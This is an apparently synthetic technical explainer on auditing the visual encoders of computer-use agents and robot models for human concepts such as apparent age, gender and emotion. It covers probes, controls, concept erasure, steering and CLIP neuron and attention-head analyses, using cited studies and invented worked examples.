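# Auditing what the visual encoders of computer-use agents and robots represent about people

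## How a screenshot or camera frame becomes an action

A visual encoder is the part of an AI model that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the rest of the model can use. Most computer-use agents have one because they operate software by looking at screenshots and responding to each one with clicks and keystrokes. Most vision-language-action models also have one, which they use to turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements.

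A screenshot may include a profile photo, and a camera frame shows whoever is in the room. The encoder's vectors can carry human concepts, meaning information about a person such as identity, apparent emotion or apparent age, whether or not the task calls for it. Auditing an encoder means finding out which human concepts its vectors hold and whether those concepts change what the agent does. Most of the direct evidence comes from tests of encoders and vision-language models (language models that also receive images) outside any working agent, so it matters which system researchers tested in each study.

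In one invented case, a company's support agent opens a customer's account page, which has a profile photo in one corner, and has to decide whether to give a refund. In another, a home robot has to put a cup on a table with a child standing beside it.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The encoder is nearly always a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into small square patches. In Google's open Gemma 4 models the patches are 16 pixels wide, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so a colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch and adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a step called attention, each layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted average computed from the other patches. After a dozen or more layers, the vector at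 the customer's chin also reflects the rest of the face, and vectors elsewhere on the page may reflect the face too, so an auditor can't assume that information about a person is only in the patches the person covers.

A small network called the projector then converts the patch vectors into visual tokens, which the language model takes as input. In Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, the projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model processes these tokens much as it processes the vectors for words, and it never receives the pixels. Qwen3-VL also sends vectors from three different depths of the encoder through separate projectors directly into the first three layers of the language model. Detail that the encoder's last layer has dropped can still reach the language model this way, and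 an audit that reads only the last layer would miss it.

A screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels divides into 4,000 patches 16 pixels square, which become 1,000 visual tokens after 2 × 2 merging. A profile photo 96 pixels square covers about nine of those tokens. Gemma 4 lets the developer cap the number of tokens per image at between 70 and 1,120. The same photo would get about ten tokens at the highest setting and less than one at the lowest, so this setting alone may determine whether the agent represents much about the customer's face. The robot's encoder typically produces a few hundred tokens per camera image, and a child who fills a quarter of the frame gets a quarter of them.

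### Two endings

For the support agent, the language model processes the instruction, the earlier steps and the visual tokens together. It then writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, followed by an action in a fixed text format. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, 2026) lists the possible actions of one such agent as clicking at coordinates (x, y), typing, dragging, running a shell command, calling an outside service and asking the user a question. A program outside the model reads the action and carries it out. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (Ant Group's Venus Team, 2026) points out that only the action, not the reasoning, reaches the environment and changes it.

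One output can contain several actions. In computer-use tasks, over 40% of Qwen-UI-Agent's action outputs were batches, which run in order without a new screenshot between actions. The agent can therefore make several clicks based on a single screenshot of the customer's page.

The robot's ending needs no text. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, describe the parts of π0.5, a widely used robot model: a SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters, a Gemma language model with 2.6 billion, and an action head with 300 million. The action head is the part that produces the movement commands (robotics papers often call it an action expert). It works by flow matching. In training, the developers take a recorded movement x₁ and random noise x₀ and mix them:

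xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

During training, the action head receives the mixture, the value of t and the vectors from the vision-language model, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the real movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and adjusts it step by step, using its own predictions, to produce a short sequence of movements.

Wulff and Cangelosi stress that the action head gets information from the camera image only through the vision-language model's vectors. If the arm swings wider because a child is there, information about the child reached the action head through those vectors, without having to be put into words. The language model can also write out reasoning, but *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, describes that output as optional. Some robot models, including OpenVLA, have no separate action head and instead pick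 movement tokens from the language model's own vocabulary. Each token stands for a small range of movement, so the output encodes a string of numbers.

### How developers train encoders

Developers usually give an agent an existing encoder rather than train a new one. The two most common families, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP, were trained on captioned images from the web. At each training step, the encoder produces a vector for every image in a batch, and a text encoder produces one for every caption. Training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for an image out of the whole batch, while SigLIP is trained to decide separately whether each image and caption match.

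Training an encoder to match images with captions can teach it human concepts that no developer chose as targets. Suppose a batch contains two photos of women at desks, one captioned "exhausted nurse at the end of a night shift" and the other "new chief executive smiles for reporters". To match them correctly, the encoder needs vectors that differ with tiredness, smiling and dress. People mention these things when they describe other people, and the objective rewards whatever helps to tell captions apart. This is an inference from how the training works, and measurement is needed to establish whether a given encoder represents a given concept. Newer training data probably strengthens the effect. For part of its data, the Qwen team replaced sparse captions with longer ones written by a language model, which describe the main subject's appearance, its surroundings and its interactions with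 other objects or people.

Meta's DINO encoders learn from images alone. Each encoder receives cropped or partly masked versions of a picture and learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits DINOv2 with capturing fine geometry and spatial structure, which suits robots that have to grasp things. Without captions, training doesn't link a face to the word "sad", but the images still show the shape of the face, so the encoder may still learn human concepts.

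### How much of the picture the vectors keep

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an image an encoder keeps beyond the gist. They froze an encoder and trained a second network, using 115,000 photos of everyday scenes, to rebuild the pixels from the vectors in the encoder's last layer. A rebuilt picture closer to the original meant that the vectors had kept more of the image.

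The main comparison was between SigLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP trains only on matching images to captions. SigLIP 2 also trains on writing captions, matching the output of a copy of itself, and predicting masked parts of the image. Reconstructions from SigLIP 2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, from 224 to 512 pixels (p < 0.01), and higher resolution generally gave better reconstructions. These encoders have plenty of room for detail, since each patch goes in as 768 pixel values and comes out as a vector of 768 numbers.

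The colour experiments are more informative for an audit. The team learned a single linear transformation that turns the vectors of a greyscale photo into those of a colour photo. It reliably coloured human skin, trees, grass and sky in new pictures. The greyscale vectors must therefore contain enough information to identify skin patches, in a form that a linear transformation can use.

These results may not fully carry over to agents. The researchers scored similarity with CLIP and SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 is from the same family as the winning encoder, which could bias its scores, although CLIP gave the same result. The reconstruction network was trained on 115,000 photos, so it can also add plausible detail that the vectors never contained. The SigLIP encoders were small versions with 93 million parameters, tested outside any agent and before any projector had merged their patches. The researchers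 also didn't check whether a rebuilt face was still recognisable as the same person.

### Which encoders current models have

SigLIP 2 is the usual choice of visual encoder. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders attached to language models, and versions of SigLIP 2 take the first nine places. SigLIP 2 is also used to train other encoders. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) reports that CogViT, the encoder in Z.ai's agent model GLM-5V-Turbo, first learned to reproduce the vectors of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, then trained on 8 billion image-text pairs.

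Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, names the model's encoder as MoonViT-V2. According to a set of research notes also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained this encoder from scratch on next-token prediction because starting from SigLIP had made training less stable. Text still shapes the encoder, so training still pushes it towards human concepts.

| Model | Type | Visual encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
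| Qwen3-VL | Vision-language model, base for agents and robots | SigLIP 2, about 400 million parameters (300 million in the smallest models) | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Vision-language model for agents | CogViT | *GLM-5V-Turbo* |
| Kimi K3 | Vision-language model | MoonViT-V2, 401 million | *Kimi K3* |
| Gemma 4 26B and 31B | Vision-language models | Google's own vision transformer, 550 million | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
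| Gemma 4 12B | Vision-language model | None | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| π0.5 | Robot model | SigLIP, 400 million | Wulff and Cangelosi |
| OpenVLA | Robot model | SigLIP and DINOv2 together | Xu and colleagues |

Computer-use agents and robots can share the same visual encoder. *VLAFlow* (2026) builds its robot models on Qwen3-VL, whose training data also includes examples of agents operating software. UI-Venus-2 starts from the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models and keeps their image processing. We can therefore learn about many products by auditing one base model. However, the Qwen team retrained its SigLIP 2 encoder along with the rest of the model on about two trillion tokens, so a finding about the public SigLIP 2 may not hold inside Qwen3-VL. The Gemma team, by contrast, kept its encoders frozen during pretraining.

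Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling have no separate encoder and feed lightly processed image patches into the language model. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 4 12B the same photos with different captions and found that the image vectors hardly changed until layer 12 of 48. Before that layer, the model processed the image largely independently of the caption, as an encoder would, so an auditor can examine those early layers instead.

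Other models, such as DeepSeek V4, have no image input. In the benchmark paper *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), DeepSeek V4 hands screen work to a second, vision-language model, so the encoder to audit is the one in that second model.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI each use a single general model to operate computers from screenshots. Neither company has published whether its current models have a separate visual encoder or, if so, which one. Outsiders can compare how these models act when given different images, but they can't examine or alter the vectors that represent those images.

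### Decodable, used, and what a text monitor gets

A human concept is decodable when a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict it from the vectors. Suppose an auditor collects the support agent's visual tokens for 2,000 profile photos and trains a probe to separate older-looking customers from younger-looking ones. If the probe is accurate on new photos, apparent age is decodable.

A model uses a concept if removing or altering that concept inside the model changes what the model does. Suppose the auditor averages the age information out of those tokens and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. If the agent now clicks "approve refund" instead of "send to supervisor", it was using apparent age.

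How strongly something shows up in a model's internal vectors can differ from how much it affects the output. The output of Gemma 4 12B depends strongly on its image vectors only through layer 22, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), so a probe that finds a customer's age in those vectors at layer 40 may have found information that has little effect on the output. When Wulff and Cangelosi swapped words such as "left" and "right" in the instructions to GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's robot model, the effects on the predicted movement were among the largest in their study, but the overall arrangement of the action head's internal vectors barely shifted. They altered only the instruction, so it remains open whether a small visual trace of a person can have a similarly large effect.

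A text monitor is a person or program that checks an agent by reading its text and action log, without its images or internal vectors. For the support agent, the monitor reads the chain of thought, if the developer makes it available, and a log line such as a click at (912, 344), neither of which includes the profile photo. For a robot that writes no reasoning, the monitor has only the instruction and a list of movement commands.

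## Testing whether an encoder holds a concept and whether the model uses it

An auditor can read an encoder's vectors to test whether a concept can be decoded from them, but has to change the vectors to test whether the model uses the concept. Researchers developed most of these methods on text models and image classifiers, and none of the studies in this section tested a working computer-use agent or robot.

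### Reading a concept from the vectors

The usual probe is linear. It takes a vector h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight and adds up the results, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled images until p is high for children, say, and low for adults.

For h, an auditor can use the vector of a single patch, the average over several patches, or the summary vector that CLIP and some other encoders produce for the whole image. The choice matters because the profile photo covers very little of the support agent's screenshot. An average over the photo's patches would reflect the customer's face, but an average over the whole page would barely reflect it.

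The weights also define a direction, since moving h along w raises the probe's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to test image classifiers. For a concept such as stripes, they gather images that show it and a set of random images, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They call this a concept activation vector, v. They then calculate how much the model's score for a class, such as zebra, would change if h moved slightly along v:

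S = ∇s(h)·v

Here ∇s(h) lists how fast the zebra score s changes with each entry of h. The final result is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. A share of 0.9 means that moving h slightly towards stripes raises the zebra score in nine photos out of ten. Any two sets of images will produce some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times. They reject the concept unless the share differs consistently from 0.5.

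A concept activation vector can still point the wrong way. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), researchers tested a model that was insensitive to a concept, so the share should have been 0.5, and found that vectors from a widely used type of classifier could give arbitrary values. Training rewards a classifier for separating the two sets by any means, including differences that have nothing to do with the concept. A simpler method avoids the classifier and subtracts one average from another:

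v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The result still depends on which images the auditor happened to collect.

For encoders that learned from captions, the auditor can get a direction without any labelled images. CLIP's text encoder produces vectors in the same space as its image vectors, so the vector for "elderly" can serve as a direction for apparent age. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, average the vectors of five phrases per group. For older people, these are "Older person", "Elderly", "Senior", "Aged face" and "Elder". They then measure how closely vectors from the image encoder line up with the averaged text vector t:

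cos(h, t) = h·t / (‖h‖ ‖t‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The choice of words matters, because "senior" in a web caption may refer to a job title. DINO encoders have no matching text encoder, so an auditor would need labelled images for those.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, measure gender associations in visual tokens inside the language model. They project each token into the space of the model's text embeddings, find the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female words, and average those words' labels (+1 for female, −1 for male). In ten images without people, the score averaged 0.001. Shuffling the labels of the listed words shrank the signal by 98%.

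The team also trained an ordinary probe on 200 examples in which the person's gender was visible, which reached 97% accuracy at layer 4. On images where gender was unclear, the probe's output and the word-based score agreed only moderately (r = 0.52), so an auditor who has time should run both.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's vectors. They gave every word a random label, the same one each time the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They then defined

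selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could learn almost any labelling, so its high score on the real labels is weak evidence about the vectors. This is the main reason to start with a linear probe.

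The auditor can give each person a random label and use it for all of that person's photos. If a probe trained on these labels does well on new photos of the same people, it is recognising individuals, and a probe for apparent age may also be scoring well by memorising who is a child. Testing on people who weren't in the training set avoids this problem. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with CelebA (202,599 photos of 10,177 people) by keeping all of a person's photos on the same side of the split.

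Images of new people from the same dataset may still share its cameras, lighting and poses, so the auditor should also test on a different dataset. The drop in performance can be large even for text. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* that an emotion probe lost about 16 percentage points between two text collections.

Another control is an untrained encoder with the same architecture but random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when researchers replaced a trained language model with a random one, so this accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. An encoder with random weights still preserves some information about the brightness, colour and shape in a picture. If a child-or-adult probe scores 75% on an untrained encoder and 92% on the trained one, training accounts for at most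 the last 17 points. The 75% still matters to an audit, because the robot can act on a crude cue such as the size of a figure.

The probe may also be relying on hair, clothing or background. *Excess Separability* (2026), which studies test questions that leak into training data, requires a probe to beat the strongest classifier built from surface differences between leaked and unleaked questions. For photos of people, an auditor can train one classifier on images with the person painted out, and others on images showing only the clothing or only the hair. If the clothing classifier reaches 90% accuracy, a probe that reaches 92% on the full image adds very little.

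Clothing affects such readings. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of a construction worker's hat to pink, the male signal fell by about half. A nurse's female signal was more than twice as strong in pink scrubs as in blue ones. The best protection against this is to use matched images that differ only in the chosen trait, provided that the editing tool changes nothing else.

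A low score needs checking too. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether probes could read an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from an encoder's representation of a greyscale picture. Training a vision-language model could make this colour harder to read in the encoder, yet probes could read it again after the projector or inside the language model. An auditor who probes only the encoder could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks a concept.

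### Changing the vectors

The bluntest intervention is mean ablation, which replaces a vector with its average over many images:

h ← h̄

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) tests vision-language models that read diagrams. The researchers replaced vectors with averages at positions where probes had scored well, in both the encoder and the language model, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from doing the same at random positions. A larger drop at the chosen positions shows that something in those vectors matters to the answer, but not which concept, because averaging removes everything specific to the image. Yasser and colleagues do the same to single attention heads, with random heads from the same layers as the control.

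Directional ablation removes much less. Given a concept direction d of length 1, it subtracts the part of h that lies along d:

h ← h − (h·d)d

If h = (5, 10) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h·d = 11, and subtracting 11d from h leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along d. Marin-Llobet and colleagues applied this subtraction to every visual token at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B, using a gender direction built from word embeddings. They then asked the model to guess the gender of people whose gender the image didn't show. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, and stayed at 0% for firefighters. The model was therefore using information along that direction, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain with only 20 images per occupation. The remaining 30% for nurses could come from gender information in other directions, tokens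 or layers.

Removing one direction may leave the two groups with different averages along another. *LEACE* (2023) introduced an eraser that removes the whole difference between the averages:

h ← h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. P then picks out the direction in which the groups differ, Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result. Afterwards both groups have the same average vector, and no linear probe can do better on that data than always giving the same answer.

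LEACE guarantees that a linear probe will score at chance only on the data used to fit the eraser, so He and colleagues don't treat that result as evidence about new images. The averages can also match overall but differ within subgroups. For example, children and adults might have the same average vector across all images but different averages among images of people sitting down. He and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. After they erased one attribute with LEACE, classifiers could still detect it in all four encoders among photos that shared the other attribute.

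Erasure can also remove too much. If most of the children in the auditor's images are sitting down, erasing the child direction also removes some information about sitting, and the robot may behave differently for that reason alone. He and colleagues prove that when two attributes are correlated, a linear eraser that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the second attribute or leave the first readable within subgroups of the second. Their alternative equalises the averages separately for sitting people and standing people, which is closer to what an auditor of apparent age needs.

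Steering adds a direction instead of removing one:

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the output changes, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, then the model responds to that direction. Marin-Llobet and colleagues passed this test too: adding a female direction to the visual tokens flipped "male" answers to "female", and a random vector didn't. Steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because the altered vector may be unlike anything a real image produces.

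Swapping visual tokens between matched images avoids that problem, since every vector comes from a real image. Suppose image A shows a child beside the table and image B shows an adult in the same place and pose. The auditor runs the model on A but replaces the tokens in a chosen set T, such as those covering the person, with the tokens from B:

hₜ(A) ← hₜ(B) for every t in T

If f is the measured behaviour, such as the arm's distance from the person, then the share of the difference that passes through those tokens is

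ρ = [f(A with tokens from B) − f(A)] / [f(B) − f(A)]

A value near 1 means the swapped tokens carry nearly all of the difference, and a value near 0 means they carry almost none. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of ratio to compare steering with a real change of image, and reports values from 0.78 to 0.98.

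The value can be low even when the model uses apparent age, because attention may already have copied information about the child into background tokens. To address this, the auditor can enlarge T or swap at an earlier layer. If the adult in B also wears different clothes, a high value may be due to the clothes rather than apparent age.

### A robot, a child and a failed erasure

These tests can seem to disagree, as in this invented example. An auditor trains a probe to tell children from adults using the home robot's visual tokens, then tests it on images of 200 new people, half of them children. The probe is right 92% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels is right 55% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance for 200 guesses. The gap is 37 points, so if the background and clothing baselines also score low, apparent age is decodable from the tokens.

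The robot swings its arm wide for 60 of the 100 images with a child and 30 of the 100 with an adult. The auditor erases the probe's direction from the visual tokens and runs the same images again, starting the action head from the same random noise so that chance can't alter the result. The robot still swings its arm wide for 60 of the images with a child and 30 of those with an adult.

The arm may be responding to how much of its path a body blocks rather than to apparent age, since children are shorter and may stand closer to the table. Images of a child and a short adult in the same position would help test this.

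The auditor may instead have erased a direction that the model doesn't rely on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a text-only model's probe for true and false statements into features. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Features chosen partly by how active they were changed the answers nearly three times as often.

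Another possibility is that the model holds the concept in more than one place. If the auditor erased it only from the tokens over the child, neighbouring tokens may still hold it, and a later layer can spread it again through attention. Qwen3-VL also has separate routes from other encoder layers, which erasing the direction only from the encoder's final output would leave untouched.

The tokens may also hold apparent age in a non-linear form. Suppose two entries of the vector are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for children and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for adults. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear eraser has no difference to remove and no linear probe can separate them. Multiplying the two entries gives +1 for every child and −1 for every adult, and later layers can compute something similar. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a small example where a curved boundary still separates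 two groups after LEACE.

New probes can help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a fresh linear probe on the erased tokens scores 54%, a small neural network scores 57%, and a linear probe five layers later scores 88%. The network's low score is evidence against a non-linear copy in those tokens, and the 88% suggests that the concept reached the later layer by another route. The auditor then erases the direction at every layer. The child count falls from 60 to 42 and the adult count stays at 30, while erasing random directions at every layer leaves the child count at 59. The robot was using something along those directions after all, and the auditor would need matched images to tell whether it was apparent age or height.

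### The best layer to read may be the wrong one to change

The erasure may also fail because the auditor applied it at the wrong layer. Wang and colleagues tested whether the layer where a probe scores highest is the best place to intervene, using three omni-modal models, which take text, sound and images. They collected 375 examples, 25 for each of five emotions in each of the three formats, and trained a linear probe at every layer of the language model. They then added an emotion direction at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the text the model wrote.

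| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The best reading and steering layers were at least seven layers apart in every model, exceeding the five-layer threshold the team had set in advance. The best steering layers all fell between about 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best reading layers ranged from 29% to the end.

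The study's headline result is a 26-fold difference in steering strength, but it compares steering at one layer with steering at four. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a joy direction at layer 27 raised the rated probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction. Adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 0.55. Adding it at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the increase at layer 27. This is the fair comparison because both use a single layer, but the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

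The evidence is weakest for MiniCPM-o. Steering it at four layers raised joy by only 0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so its apparent best layer for steering may mostly reflect noise. For the reading scores, the researchers trained probes on sound or images and tested them on text. A probe that only had to read emotion from images might peak at a different layer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates for the next word at layer 23. By layer 27 the model's wording was largely fixed, so the emotion was easy to read but hard to change. A robot's action head doesn't depend on a choice of words, so the useful layers may be different in a robot.

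Chameleon-7B shows a different pattern. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that intervention worked best at layer 5, where the probe was also perfect. But the probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so its scores alone wouldn't have identified layer 5 as the best place to intervene. The safest course is to intervene at several layers across the whole model and treat the probe's best layer as one candidate.

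### How strongly different visual concepts can be pushed

The number of layers an auditor has to cover may depend on the concept. Deng and colleagues compared four kinds of visual concept (objects, visual styles, emotions and abstract ideas such as justice) in six vision-language models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the differences between the models' vectors. They added this average difference at one layer at a time with α = 1 and had GPT-4o judge whether the concept appeared in the model's description of a new image.

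At the best layer, steering succeeded 75% of the time for emotions, 59% for objects, 26% for styles and 25% for abstract ideas, averaged over the six models. The team also scored how evenly the successes were spread over the layers, from 0 (all from one layer) to 1 (equally from every layer). Objects scored 0.07, emotions 0.34 and abstract ideas 0.43. An auditor who picks the wrong layer could therefore miss most of an object's effect. Steering an abstract idea may require changes at many layers. The study didn't include apparent age or vulnerability, so their scores are unknown.

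Differences in the set-up account for some of the contrast. Each object pair was a picture and a copy with one thing edited out, but each emotion pair was two different pictures, with a contented scene as the comparison, so an emotion vector may also reflect differences in scenery. The prompts differed too. Asking about the image's emotional atmosphere invites an emotion word more directly than "describe the image concisely" invites the name of an object. The vectors came from the last token of the prompt inside the language model, so the results concern how the language model handles visual concepts after the encoder has processed the image.

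Adding an object's vector raised the internal score for the object's name more with a blank white image than with a natural scene, but the model mentioned the object less often with the blank image. An auditor should therefore steer on realistic screenshots and camera frames, and measure what the agent does as well as its internal scores.

The researchers also subtracted object vectors to see whether the models would stop mentioning objects in the picture. Mentions dropped sharply when they did this in the deeper layers. Yet the model's internal score for the missing word rose, multiplying its unnormalised probability by between a million and a hundred million. Deng and colleagues think the model compensates by relying more on the image, but acknowledge that they inferred this from behaviour and didn't observe it directly. If they are right, a robot could stop describing the child after an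 intervention while information about the child's presence remained available to its action head.

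## Finding human concepts in neurons, attention heads and sparse features

A probe trained to detect apparent age can't show what else the encoder represents. The support agent's encoder may also distinguish pregnant customers from others, but the auditor won't learn this from probes unless someone thinks to collect and label photos of pregnant people. The auditor can instead start with a single neuron, an attention head or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, look at what it responds to, and name it afterwards. Researchers have mostly done this with CLIP, outside any working agent.

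### Neurons in early CLIP models

A neuron is a single entry in the vector that a layer produces. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons near the end of the image encoder in four early CLIP models. The encoders were convolutional networks, an older design than the vision transformer. For each neuron, the team looked at the photos that activated it most, an image generated to activate it strongly, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They then chose a label by hand. In a sample of 50 neurons, they could interpret 76% (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several different things, and the team couldn't make sense of the remaining 6%.

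Some CLIP neurons responded to a particular person. A Spider-Man neuron was active for photos of the costume, drawings and the printed word "spider". The researchers looked most closely at a Donald Trump neuron, labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. Photos of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly, so an auditor couldn't identify the person in a picture from a moderate activation. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated one, so an ordinary customer is very unlikely to have their own neuron.

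Dozens of neurons responded to emotions. Facial expressions, body language, drawings and words could all activate them, and a surprise neuron was active even when most of the face was hidden. Goh and colleagues stress that these neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what the person feels.

Besides neurons for age and gender, the search found individual neurons closely linked to traits that an auditor might not think to label, such as disability, mental health and pregnancy. Another neuron seemed to represent parenthood, because it responded to children, toys, children's drawings and words such as "mom" and "dad". In the home robot, a child's drawing on the fridge could activate a neuron like this with no child in the room. OpenAI described a "Middle East" neuron that was also associated with terrorism, and Fortune (2021) reported that the researchers had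 found a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

These labels describe what activates a neuron, but not whether the model's output depends on it. Goh and colleagues treat the sensitive neurons as a warning sign, but note that a network can have them without being prejudiced. Printed words also complicate audits of screenshots. When the word "iPod" appeared several times over a photo of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. The support agent's page is mostly text, so if a pregnancy neuron is active, the auditor should change the photo and the words separately to see which activates it.

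### Splitting an image vector into attention heads

Each attention layer in a vision transformer contains several heads, which compute their own weighted averages of the patches. The CLIP model that Yasser and colleagues audited, ViT-L-14, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so 384 heads in total. Every layer adds its output to a running vector, so the final summary vector m is a sum:

m = starting vector + 384 head contributions + 24 feed-forward contributions

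The feed-forward parts process each position's vector separately, after attention has mixed them. A single head contributes

c = Σᵢ P(αᵢ W zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the vector at position i, αᵢ is the attention the head gives it, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. P converts the result into CLIP's shared image and text space, so an auditor can compare each head's contribution with a text direction such as the one for "elderly".

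Yasser and colleagues labeled the heads with an existing algorithm, TextSpan, which finds the description that accounts for most of the variation in a head's contributions across images, removes that description's direction, and repeats on what is left. They added 42 occupations and six demographic groups to TextSpan's 3,497 general descriptions and kept the top 20 for each head. If a gender description is among those 20, the head probably separates images by gender.

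They chose which heads to ablate with a different score. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all photos of that occupation, then compared the average with the phrases for the occupation and for each demographic group. They flagged a head if the average matched one demographic group clearly better than the next and its match with the occupation wasn't negligible, using a threshold for each condition.

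The test used 25,416 photos of people in 42 occupations, from a benchmark called FACET. CLIP had to pick the occupation and was right 64.3% of the time. The team measured gender bias with Cramér's V, which for two groups is

V = √(χ² / N)

where N is the number of photos and χ² measures how far the model's answers depart from what they would be if they didn't depend on gender. V is 0 when men and women get the same mix of answers. If a model called 40 of 100 male doctors and 80 of 100 female doctors nurses, and got the rest right, V would be about 0.41. The headline figure is the average V over occupations with a statistically significant gender difference, of which there were 19 at the start.

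Ablating four heads in the last three layers cut V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.7%. The effect was much larger for doctors, and most of it came from head 4 in the final layer, as these percentages show:

| Heads ablated | Male doctors called doctor | Male doctors called nurse | Female doctors called doctor | Female doctors called nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 39.4 | 13.4 | 78.2 |
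| Final layer, head 4 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 26.3 | 60.9 |
| All four | 38.3 | 36.7 | 29.6 | 55.3 |

CLIP was therefore using information from these heads to choose an occupation. After the ablation, it still called female doctors nurses far more often than male doctors. Its accuracy on photos of nurses also fell by 5.4 percentage points, because the same heads had made CLIP more likely to choose "nurse" in general.

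As a control, the team ablated ten random sets of four heads, matched by layer. V averaged 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so removing four random late heads doesn't usually reduce the bias.

However, the comparison favours the chosen heads. The team tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds, ablated the heads that each pair selected, and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. They then reported V on the same images. The random sets were not chosen through such a search. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity but argue that it is limited, because the search adjusted only two thresholds and the heads' scores came from text comparisons that didn't use the ablation results. TextSpan also assigned labels such as "A photo of a woman" to the dominant head. The head probably does carry gender information, but the drop of 0.019 may be an overestimate.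 Choosing the thresholds on half of the photos and measuring V on the other half would show by how much.

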